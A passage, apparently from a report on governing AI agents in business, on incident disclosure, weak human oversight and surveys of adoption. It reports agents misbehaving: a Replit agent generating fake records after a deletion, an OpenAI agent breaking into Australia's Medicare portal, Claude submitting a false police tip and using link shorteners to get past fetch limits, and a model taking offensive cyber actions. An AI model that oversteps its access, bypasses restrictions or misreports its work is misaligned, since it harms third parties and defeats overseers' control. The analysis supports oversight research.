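An agent's reports can also be false. Telang and colleagues write that after the Replit deletion, the agent generated thousands of fake records and misleading system messages, which slowed the response. The reasoning a model writes while it works is worth keeping because it is better evidence than an explanation the model gives later. But the model also generates this reasoning, and it may leave out something that affected the result.

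A better test is to change one thing and run the task again. The owner could run a test copy of the agent on the same request and documents 100 times, 50 with "share transparently" in its instructions and 50 without. If the discount appears in 20 of the summaries written with the phrase and only one written without it, the phrase very probably contributed. If it appears about equally often in both sets, the owner should look for another cause, whatever explanation the agent gave. This test works only if the supplier still offers the same version of the model.

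Anthropic used this method after some of its models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. To test whether a model had acted this way because it believed it was in a simulation, researchers edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that it was not. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so such a belief cannot fully explain what it did. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

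Telang and colleagues want records that let a company reconstruct the reasoning behind any action, including why the agent believed it was allowed to share the terms. An audit trail can establish what the agent received and did, and repeated runs can show which inputs tend to produce the mistake, but neither can prove what caused one particular post. The supplier and the courts may not need to know the cause. Rivers decided Moffatt's case without finding out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

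### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

In the Slack example, the supplier found out and complained. Often the people affected know nothing until the company tells them, as in two incidents in the summer of 2026. Both involved agents that AI laboratories were running in their own training, testing or internal work, rather than ordinary business deployments, so they are not evidence of how often a company's refund or procurement agent would do something similar. They are relevant here mainly because of what happened afterwards.

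In June an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the breach involved an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

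OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not know about the breach until OpenAI emailed it on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

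The agency added a little more delay because nobody noticed OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours in its inbox for security tips from the public. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, which is weaker than showing that the model did not access them. The training company SANS draws the same distinction in a checklist for security teams, where it asks whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files or only say they had found no sign of it. Services Australia needed its own logs to check OpenAI's account, and took until 15 September to confirm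 that the vulnerability existed.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon answered for the company in public, but legal liability is less clear. Computer-crime offences usually require that someone intended the unauthorised access, and the agent's task was only to research spending. The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

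The Philadelphia incident was smaller. On 18 July, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One was a city police page for submitting information about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip that said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

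Two days after that notice, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts such cases into four groups: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on which pages it could fetch. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can do little to check that judgement.

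A retailer has less reason to wait than these laboratories did, because it normally knows whose order or account its agent handled. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer can tell the affected customer that day and send an explanation when it has one. European data-protection law takes a similar approach, generally giving companies 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach and letting them supply details later.

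### The US guidance and the people harmed

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, but say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. They call these systems "super intelligence" agents, but their definition, a generative model plus software that gives it tools, also fits the refund agent.

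Several of the practices would suit a retailer. The agencies recommend deciding beforehand what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, running drills, and setting up a channel for outsiders to report problems. They also ask organisations to look at near-misses, events that caused no incident but easily could have. For example, if the validation layer blocks a $5,000 credit, no money is lost, but the owner should still find out why the agent proposed it.

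The agencies' definition of a "control incident" is narrower than a company needs. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's policies or controls, including unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. It excludes harm caused mainly by prompt injection, because an attacker supplied the instruction. The Slack post is hard to classify because the agent had an instruction that arguably covered it. However the post is classified, the supplier's discount is no longer secret, so the company should decide whether to notify based on who was harmed rather than on the definition.

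Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, complains that the playbook still leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some merit because the practices are voluntary and addressed mainly to the organisation whose agent caused the harm. Services Australia, as the affected party, had to notice an email, work out whether the claim was true and secure its portal, using information that OpenAI chose to send.

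Companies can prepare for that position too. One item on the SANS checklist is whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. The retailer could publish a security contact that someone monitors at weekends, and list what it would request from the other side: the times of access, the accounts and commands the agent used, and a copy of everything it took.

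## Does calling an agent an employee weaken supervision?

Owners, approvals and audit trails depend on people looking carefully at what an agent has done. Kropp and colleagues warn that managers look less carefully when their company treats the agent as an employee. The experiment behind that warning, which Wiles and colleagues reported in March 2026, found this effect only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, and not across all the managers who took part.

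### An experiment with 813 managers

Wiles came across the practice at a conference where two HR executives recommended it as a way to raise productivity, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). Wiles and three BCG researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

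About a week later, the researchers invited the same people back and gave each of them 20 minutes to review five documents with deliberate errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget reports. The researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The researchers excluded 44 people who failed an attention check, which left 813.

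The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors) and recall (the share of the real errors that the manager flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Precision is 0.7, recall is 0.35 and F1 is about 0.47. A manager who flagged everything would have perfect recall but a poor F1 score, because most of the flags would be wrong.

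On average, the label made almost no difference, and Wiles and colleagues report no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. Among the 713 managers who submitted their reviews, those checking the AI tool's work scored 0.48, and those checking ALEX-3's work scored 0.003 lower. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely. Managers were about equally likely to ask for a second reviewer under either label.

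### Managers whose companies chart their agents

The results looked different for managers who had said in the survey that their company lists agents on its charts:

| Outcome | All managers: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Companies that chart agents: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for a second reviewer when this could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
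| Responsibility the manager accepted | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility the manager gave the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Managers in this group caught about 30% of the errors when they believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts, compared with 37% when they believed they had used a tool. More of their flags were also wrong.

Wiles explained the idea to HCAMag using the example of a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think Steve made it. Wiles and colleagues expected this mainly in companies that have made the AI's role as an employee seem real, since managers elsewhere may dismiss "AI employee" as mere talk.

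The responsibility figures roughly measure the accountability wedge. Managers at these companies assigned about 27% of the responsibility to ALEX-3, compared with 19% for the tool. When the author was the human Alex, managers in the full sample kept about 56% for themselves and assigned about a third to their team, whose members, unlike ALEX-3, can face consequences.

The rise in requests for a second reviewer is harder to interpret. When asking carried no penalty, nearly everyone wanted a second review. The researchers then gave managers who asked three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and took away three if they had caught more. The average manager had caught well under half, so asking was usually the right decision, although Kropp told Rogelberg that asking colleagues to check ALEX-3's work amounts to "passing the buck". By the paper's measure, managers at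 companies that put agents on their organization charts made the right decision about 17 percentage points more often with ALEX-3 than with the tool, partly because they had missed more errors.

Extra reviews might even make up for the errors these managers missed. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of whatever the first one missed. The total share of errors caught would then be:

AI tool: 0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49

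AI employee: 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49

The documents would end up equally accurate, but the company would pay for 22 more second reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewers also relaxed because ALEX-3 was an "employee", the total would fall to about 0.45. The experiment did not include second reviews, so it cannot show which outcome would happen.

### How reliable is the subgroup result?

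Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, comparing ALEX-3 with the tool is fair even within the subgroup. But they could not assign whether a company lists its agents on its organization chart. Companies that do are larger, and their managers use AI more. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily AI use produced the same pattern, and none did. Another possible explanation is that agents at these companies work well. A manager who has seen a year of good drafts from an agent has a reason to check the next one less closely, and the chart may have little effect on that decision.

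The chart question may also be an imprecise measure. Managers at companies that chart agents were more likely to say that their company frames AI as a teammate. But they were also more likely to say that it frames AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and that it discourages people from using AI (18% against 9%). Some may work at large companies that send mixed messages, and others may tend to answer yes.

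The subgroup is small. If it included 23% of the 813 managers, it had about 190 people, or some 60 for each version of the story. The paper's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones and can make results look significant more easily. The difference between the two kinds of company is significant at the usual 5% level for accuracy and at the 1% level for second reviews. For blame it is significant only at the 10% level, so the shift in responsibility is the least certain of the three findings.

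Researchers who examine enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance, so it matters whether they chose this subgroup beforehand. The study's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes but mentions neither organisation charts nor blame. The full analysis plan may cover both, but it is not public. The registration also shows that the experiment ran in January 2026, not January 2025 as the paper states.

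The descriptions of the drafts differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. Many people would check a new tool more closely than one they had used for half a year. The task was also a simulation, so managers had never worked with ALEX-3 and no budget depended on their review.

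A July 2026 version of the paper has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. According to HCAMag, it still finds a 16% fall in error detection at companies that list agents on their org charts and hardly any effect for most managers. The subgroup result is strong enough to justify another test, particularly of second reviews, but too uncertain for a company to predict how its own managers will behave.

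### What the press reported

Much of the coverage presents the subgroup's results as if they applied to everyone. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, writes that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee". BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* gives the same figure, along with the 9-point and 8-point shifts in responsibility, as findings from a study of more than 1,200 managers. The 18% probably comes from recall, which fell by about 7 points from 37%, but only at companies that list agents on their org charts. Across all managers who submitted reviews, recall fell by 0.3 points.

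Rogelberg writes that managers who reviewed the AI employee's work reported 7% more concern about losing their jobs and 10% less trust in how their company would use AI. But the experiment found no effect on job fear and did not report any results on trust. In the full sample, the share of managers worried about their jobs was 0.7 percentage points lower with ALEX-3 than with the tool, a difference well within chance. Both claims resemble correlations from the earlier survey, in which managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate worried more about their jobs and trusted the company's plans less. Those leaders may also have been cutting jobs, which would worry staff whatever the leaders called the software.

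BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports a similar finding more carefully. It describes an association between leaders framing AI as people and managers being 13% more likely to feel unsure of their professional identity. Krass reports that the overall differences were insignificant and the large ones came from a subgroup, but still lists eroded trust among the experiment's results.

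Widespread reports that the employee label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI also match the paper. However, about 90% of the managers who read about a tool already wanted to adopt AI at work, so that figure had little room to rise.

### When people take more of the blame themselves

A second set of experiments appears to contradict the accountability wedge. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people assign more responsibility to a human whose teammate is an AI than to one whose teammate is another human.

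In the first of their four studies, 302 people imagined working at a bank with either an AI or a human colleague. The pair processed loan applications and the result was discriminatory, but nothing in the story showed who had caused it. Participants rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when the colleague was an AI and 41 when it was a person. In the later studies the gap ranged from 9 to 14 points, whether participants judged themselves or someone else, and whether the harm was serious or just a filing error.

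Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as bound by its instructions and its role, so they hold the human responsible for questioning or overruling it. The studies did not support two rival explanations, that AI threatens people's sense of worth and that people think it lacks a mind. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but they have published their data.

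Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human colleague with an AI, whereas the main result from Wiles and colleagues compares two descriptions of an AI. In the Wiles data, the comparison closest to Nyilasy's is between ALEX-3 and the human Alex. At companies that do not chart agents, managers accepted about 4 points more responsibility for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's. This difference is in the same direction as in the bank studies but could be due to chance. At companies that do chart agents, managers accepted about 6 points less responsibility for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's.

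The participants' roles and the timing also differed. In the bank studies, the human and the AI were partners, and participants knew that harm had occurred. The managers were supervising a subordinate's drafts, and nothing had gone wrong yet. Both findings could be true, since a customer-service representative might rely on the refund agent all week without checking its work and still feel guilty when a wrong payment is discovered. A company should therefore not treat remorse after a mistake as evidence that people were checking beforehand.

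### Checking is weak without the employee label too

Even the managers who believed they had used an AI tool caught only about 41% of the errors. Recent studies of people who oversee agents find similarly weak checking, and in most of these studies the agents have no job title or place on an organization chart.

One cause is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve after many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment that replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more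 requests.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own at risk. But other evidence suggests that developers with real files at risk tire of approvals too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

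Fewer approval requests do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When people reviewed every action individually, about 40% of those seven went through. Another group first wrote general rules, such as whether the agent could spend money or delete things. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went through. Most people had set their rules to "ask" and then approved the agent's requests.

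The other cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have helped much. Time was a better guide, as participants spent about 11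 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 6 on those where they missed it.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds for refunds, a representative who catches the agent paying a customer twice may check the next case closely and then relax after a few correct ones.

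Skill also helps, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from people with little knowledge of the task or little stake in it. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. The managers reviewing ALEX-3's drafts knew this kind of document well but had little at stake, so they might review drafts better at work than the experiment suggests.

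People also supervise agents in ways other than approving single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Part of the gap may be because plans are more often a matter of taste, but a plan also gives the user more to judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes setting an agent's limits beforehand, watching it work and auditing it afterwards. It finds all three necessary but limited.

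People have less reason to check an agent as it becomes more reliable, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, so better agents will not fix weak supervision by themselves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue, in research summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that companies then find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check the agents. Companies would have this problem whether or not they called the agents employees.

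### A test in real workplaces

A field experiment could isolate the effect of the label. Several companies would give the same agent to many teams and randomly choose how to present it to each team. At the retailer, half the teams would work with "Rosie", which would have a job title and a place on the organisation chart, and the other half with "refund-service-2", which would have neither. The model, permissions, human owner, review instructions and start date would be the same for both. Because teams would be assigned at random, differences between companies that choose to list agents on their charts and companies that don't could not explain the result.

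The researchers would then need to measure how many mistakes each team misses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. The retailer could add wrong refunds to the cases representatives review and have the payment system hold them so no money moves. Suppose representatives catch 37% of planted errors and the label reduces this by 7 percentage points, as in the subgroup. The researchers would need roughly 700 planted errors under each label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, since one careless representative may miss several.

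The test should last for months, because reviewers' attention fades with routine and the "employee" label may lose its effect. It should measure the time reviewers spend and the errors that remain after any second review, to show whether extra reviews catch missed errors or only add work. The researchers should publish their analysis plan beforehand, including any comparison between companies that already list agents on their organization charts and those that do not.

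The same experiment could test whether making one person accountable fixes the problem. Within each group, half the teams would have a named person who answers for the agent's mistakes, and half would have only the company's usual rules. If teams with an accountable person catch as many errors from Rosie as from refund-service-2, a company could keep the name Rosie without weakening supervision. If they still catch fewer from Rosie, the company should drop the name.

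## What surveys and field studies of adoption show

Telang and colleagues argue that companies' lack of preparation limits what agents do more than the technology does. If they are right, we would expect people who run agent projects to name weak controls as a main obstacle, and companies with better controls to get further with agents. Several surveys offer evidence on these predictions, but most record executives' impressions, and many come from firms that sell controls for agents.

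### Who is scaling agents

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22%. Respondents judged for themselves whether their company was "scaling", which means the stage after experiments and pilots.

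Most of the growth at large companies seems to have come from projects that were already under way. Within a year, the share of these companies with no agents fell by only 3 percentage points, from 30% to 27%, while the share still experimenting or running pilots fell by 10, from 43% to 33%. These changes are approximate because the mix of respondents differs from year to year.

Within companies, agents are less widespread than the 40% suggests. No more than 12% of all respondents report agents in any single function, and the most common functions are IT, knowledge management and software engineering. A large retailer that used agents only in its IT department would still count towards the 40%.

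AI use has grown faster than its reported effect on profit. About 37% of respondents say AI has added to their company's operating profit, about the same as last year, although 80% say it has made them personally more productive.

### What McKinsey's high performers have in common

Tinkoff and colleagues also look at "high performers", respondents who attribute at least 5% of their company's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them say their companies have fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. They are also more likely to say their companies have defined when a person must check a model's output, and much more likely to say their companies are working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

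Only 92 respondents are high performers, so each of their percentages could be off by about 9 points. The gap in workflow redesign is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Redesigning workflows may raise profits, or profitable companies may have more money for redesigns. An executive who led a redesign may also give AI more credit for the results. High performers are 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling agents for work other than coding, so a larger share of them need to prevent unauthorised actions by agents.

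Cost is a more direct obstacle. A fifth of respondents say operating costs, including fees for the tokens that models process, have limited their company's use of AI, and about one in ten say this of agents. High performers report cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as others do, so cost seems to restrain heavy users more than it deters newcomers. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the report, says companies' token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. Some controls add to the cost, such as a second model that looks for suspicious refunds, because they also use tokens.

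Tinkoff and colleagues give no comparable figure for companies held back by weak governance. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the report, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change", which is close to what Telang and colleagues believe. But this is her interpretation as a consultant, and the survey did not measure it.

### How engineers limit the agents they deploy

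Engineers can describe an agent's limits in more detail than executives can. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. Of the 86 systems in the survey that were in production or a pilot, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

These percentages describe fewer systems than the headline numbers suggest, because respondents could skip any question. Sixty answered the one about steps, so 68% means 41 systems. The study's abstract also says that 74% of systems "depend primarily on human evaluation", but only 31 people answered that question, and they could choose several methods. The figure therefore means only that 23 of the 31 used human checks. About half used a model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents were recruited through Berkeley events,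 an industry meetup and the researchers' professional networks, and several technology companies supported the work with gifts. Most deployed agents in this sample clearly had little autonomy, but the exact shares could easily differ elsewhere.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, engineers kept the agent under control by fixing the main sequence of work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment where software checked the results.

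Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems and proposes repairs, which engineers carry out. Another team hid its production tools behind simpler interfaces that exposed only what the agent needed. A different team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it but found that the agent could still bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

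These findings support engineering limits at least as much as management. A read-only connection works without a supervisor's attention, whether or not anyone thinks of the agent as a colleague. The approval steps fit the staff comparison better, since an engineer reviews a proposed repair much as a manager reviews a junior employee's work. Teams also chose their users cautiously. About half of the deployed agents served the company's own employees, partly because mistakes inside a company do less harm and someone is usually nearby to correct them.

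The study also predates the models that companies can buy now. Teams that named their models mentioned Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Step limits raise reliability because each step may fail, so teams with better models may since have relaxed them. They have less reason to relax read-only access, which limits the damage from any mistake, however rare. Pan and colleagues suspect that human review will last as a deliberate design choice, not just a stopgap.

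The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports somewhat newer figures on autonomy, from a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 13% said their organisations ran agents fully autonomously, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. The approach of the 53% resembles the top rung of Telang and colleagues' autonomy ladder, where an agent works alone within narrow limits.

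The same respondents described weaker enforcement than that rung requires. 38% said an action outside an agent's scope needs a person's approval, 24% said it must be logged, and only 11% said software blocks it automatically. At the retailer, a log entry would record the $5,000 credit only after the money had gone.

### Is governance the main obstacle?

People in different jobs give different answers about what makes it hard for companies to fully scale agents. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organisations surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk as the top barrier, well ahead of regulation or technical limitations. But McKinsey chose respondents who were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment.

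Pan and colleagues asked engineers in their survey to rank five kinds of challenge, and only 29 answered. Eleven of them (38%) ranked technical performance first, five (17%) compliance and user trust, and one (3%) transparency and governance.

Part of the disagreement is about labels. If the refund agent decides identical claims differently, an engineer answering Pan and colleagues' survey would probably call this a reliability problem, which falls under technical performance. A risk officer might call it a security and risk concern, and Telang and colleagues would call it a failure of control. The other frictions Telang and colleagues describe also fall under different survey categories, with document versions under data integrity and responsibility for mistakes under governance. The 3% figure therefore understates how much these engineers were concerned with governance in Telang and colleagues'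 broad sense.

Both surveys also miss some cases. Pan and colleagues analysed agents that had reached at least a pilot, so their survey leaves out agents that a legal department rejected at the planning stage. The risk officers in the other survey may know about those rejections, but they have less to do with agents that never worked well enough for anyone to submit them. A better survey would include questions about the last agent project that a company delayed or cancelled, who made that decision and on what evidence.

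Businesses in general report more ordinary obstacles to adopting AI. In June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked firms what had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI. Among those with at least ten employees, 41% reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, reported by about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% of firms cited cost, depending on their size, and fewer cited regulation. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) lists lack of skills as the leading barrier, followed by uncertainty about legal consequences and concerns about data protection.

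These official figures cover every kind of AI, including tools that only draft text for a person to check. A company needs fewer controls to let staff use AI to draft emails than to let an agent issue refunds, so the figures probably understate governance problems for agents. They do show that a company may lack the people to build an agent long before it has to decide what the agent may do.

### Forecasts of cancelled projects

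In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would scrap more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Pan and colleagues cite a Reuters report of this forecast among studies showing that agent deployments often fail or underdeliver, but nobody can check the forecast until the deadline passes. Gartner expected projects to end because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls, so even an accurate forecast would not show that poor governance was the cause.

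Cancelling a project can also be good management. If the retailer tests three refund agents and keeps the best one, it has cancelled two-thirds of its projects. A count of cancellations would need to distinguish pilots that served their purpose from systems that a company relied on and then withdrew.

Expectations about AI at work have recently proved unreliable. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce over the next year. In the 2026 survey, only 14% said it had. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded does not explain the gap.

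### The 91% and the 10%

One of the most repeated claims about agents is that 91% of organisations use them and only 10% have a strategy for managing them. Both numbers come from Okta's *AI at Work 2025* (2025), which is based on a survey of 260 executives, mostly heads of technology and security, in April and May 2025. Okta commissioned the survey and sells identity software, including products for controlling agents.

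The recruiters phoned candidates first and sent the survey only to those with relevant experience. This is a reasonable way to find informed opinions, but it gives a poor estimate of how many organisations use agents because executives without AI experience were less likely to take part. SecurityBrief UK repeats the 91% figure and adds that most of the companies were still in early or limited stages of deployment.

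The 10% refers to organisations with a well-developed strategy for "non-human identities", which include devices, ordinary programs and automated services as well as agents. A company with careful rules for its three agents might still answer no because it had never dealt with hundreds of old service accounts. In an April 2026 opinion piece, *AI agents are acting like employees*, Okta executive Mountstephen (2026) called the findings "our latest research" and instead described the 10% as organisations with a clear strategy for managing agents.

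Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers. Of the executives, 53% said their organisation had an established strategy guiding its use of AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10% from Okta's earlier survey, because the two surveys asked about different kinds of strategy.

In the new survey, 92% of executives reported widespread or moderate use of agents. The question defined agents as systems that decide and act without human intervention, but its examples included Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, which many people use to draft emails or suggest code. An executive whose staff used Copilot only for drafting could reasonably have reported agent use, even if no system at the company acted without human intervention.

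Executives' confidence is also a poor measure of control. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation, yet 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. At least half of respondents must have reported both, so high confidence often did not mean that a company had known about every agent. Some respondents may have become confident because they found an unknown agent and then searched for others.

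### What counts as an incident

Estimates of how many organisations have had trouble with AI range from 8% to 95%:

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations, through people working on AI governance, risk or investment | AI-related incidents | About 8% |
| Okta | 292 executives | AI-related security issues or close calls | 58% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Incidents related to AI agents | 65% |
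| Gravitee | 750 technology executives | Agent-related security or privacy incidents, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs at companies with over 1,000 employees | Insider incidents linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% |

Some of this range comes from how the surveys worded their questions. Suppose the refund agent proposes a $5,000 credit and the validation layer blocks it. An Okta respondent could count that as a close call. A respondent to the survey by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, could count it as a suspected incident if nobody yet knew why the agent had proposed it. A McKinsey respondent might leave it out because no money moved and no customer noticed.

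Trellix's 95% is the weakest measure of harm because, as Pogorelec points out, it counts any linked incident and doesn't show how many were serious. Of the 600 companies surveyed, 587 had experienced an insider incident. At those companies, people caused most incidents on average. Carelessness by employees and other trusted users accounted for 43% and deliberate abuse by such users for 29%, while agents and other autonomous systems accounted for 28%.

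In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, by contrast, none of the respondents who reported an incident said that it had caused no material harm. They may have remembered only the damaging incidents, or the question may have made it hard to report harmless ones. Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

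McKinsey's 8% is not necessarily more accurate. Its respondents included people who run AI governance programmes, who may set a high bar for calling something an incident. They could also report only what their organisations had detected, so a company that keeps poor logs may report no incidents even if some occurred. The surveys do not show whether serious agent incidents are rare or common.

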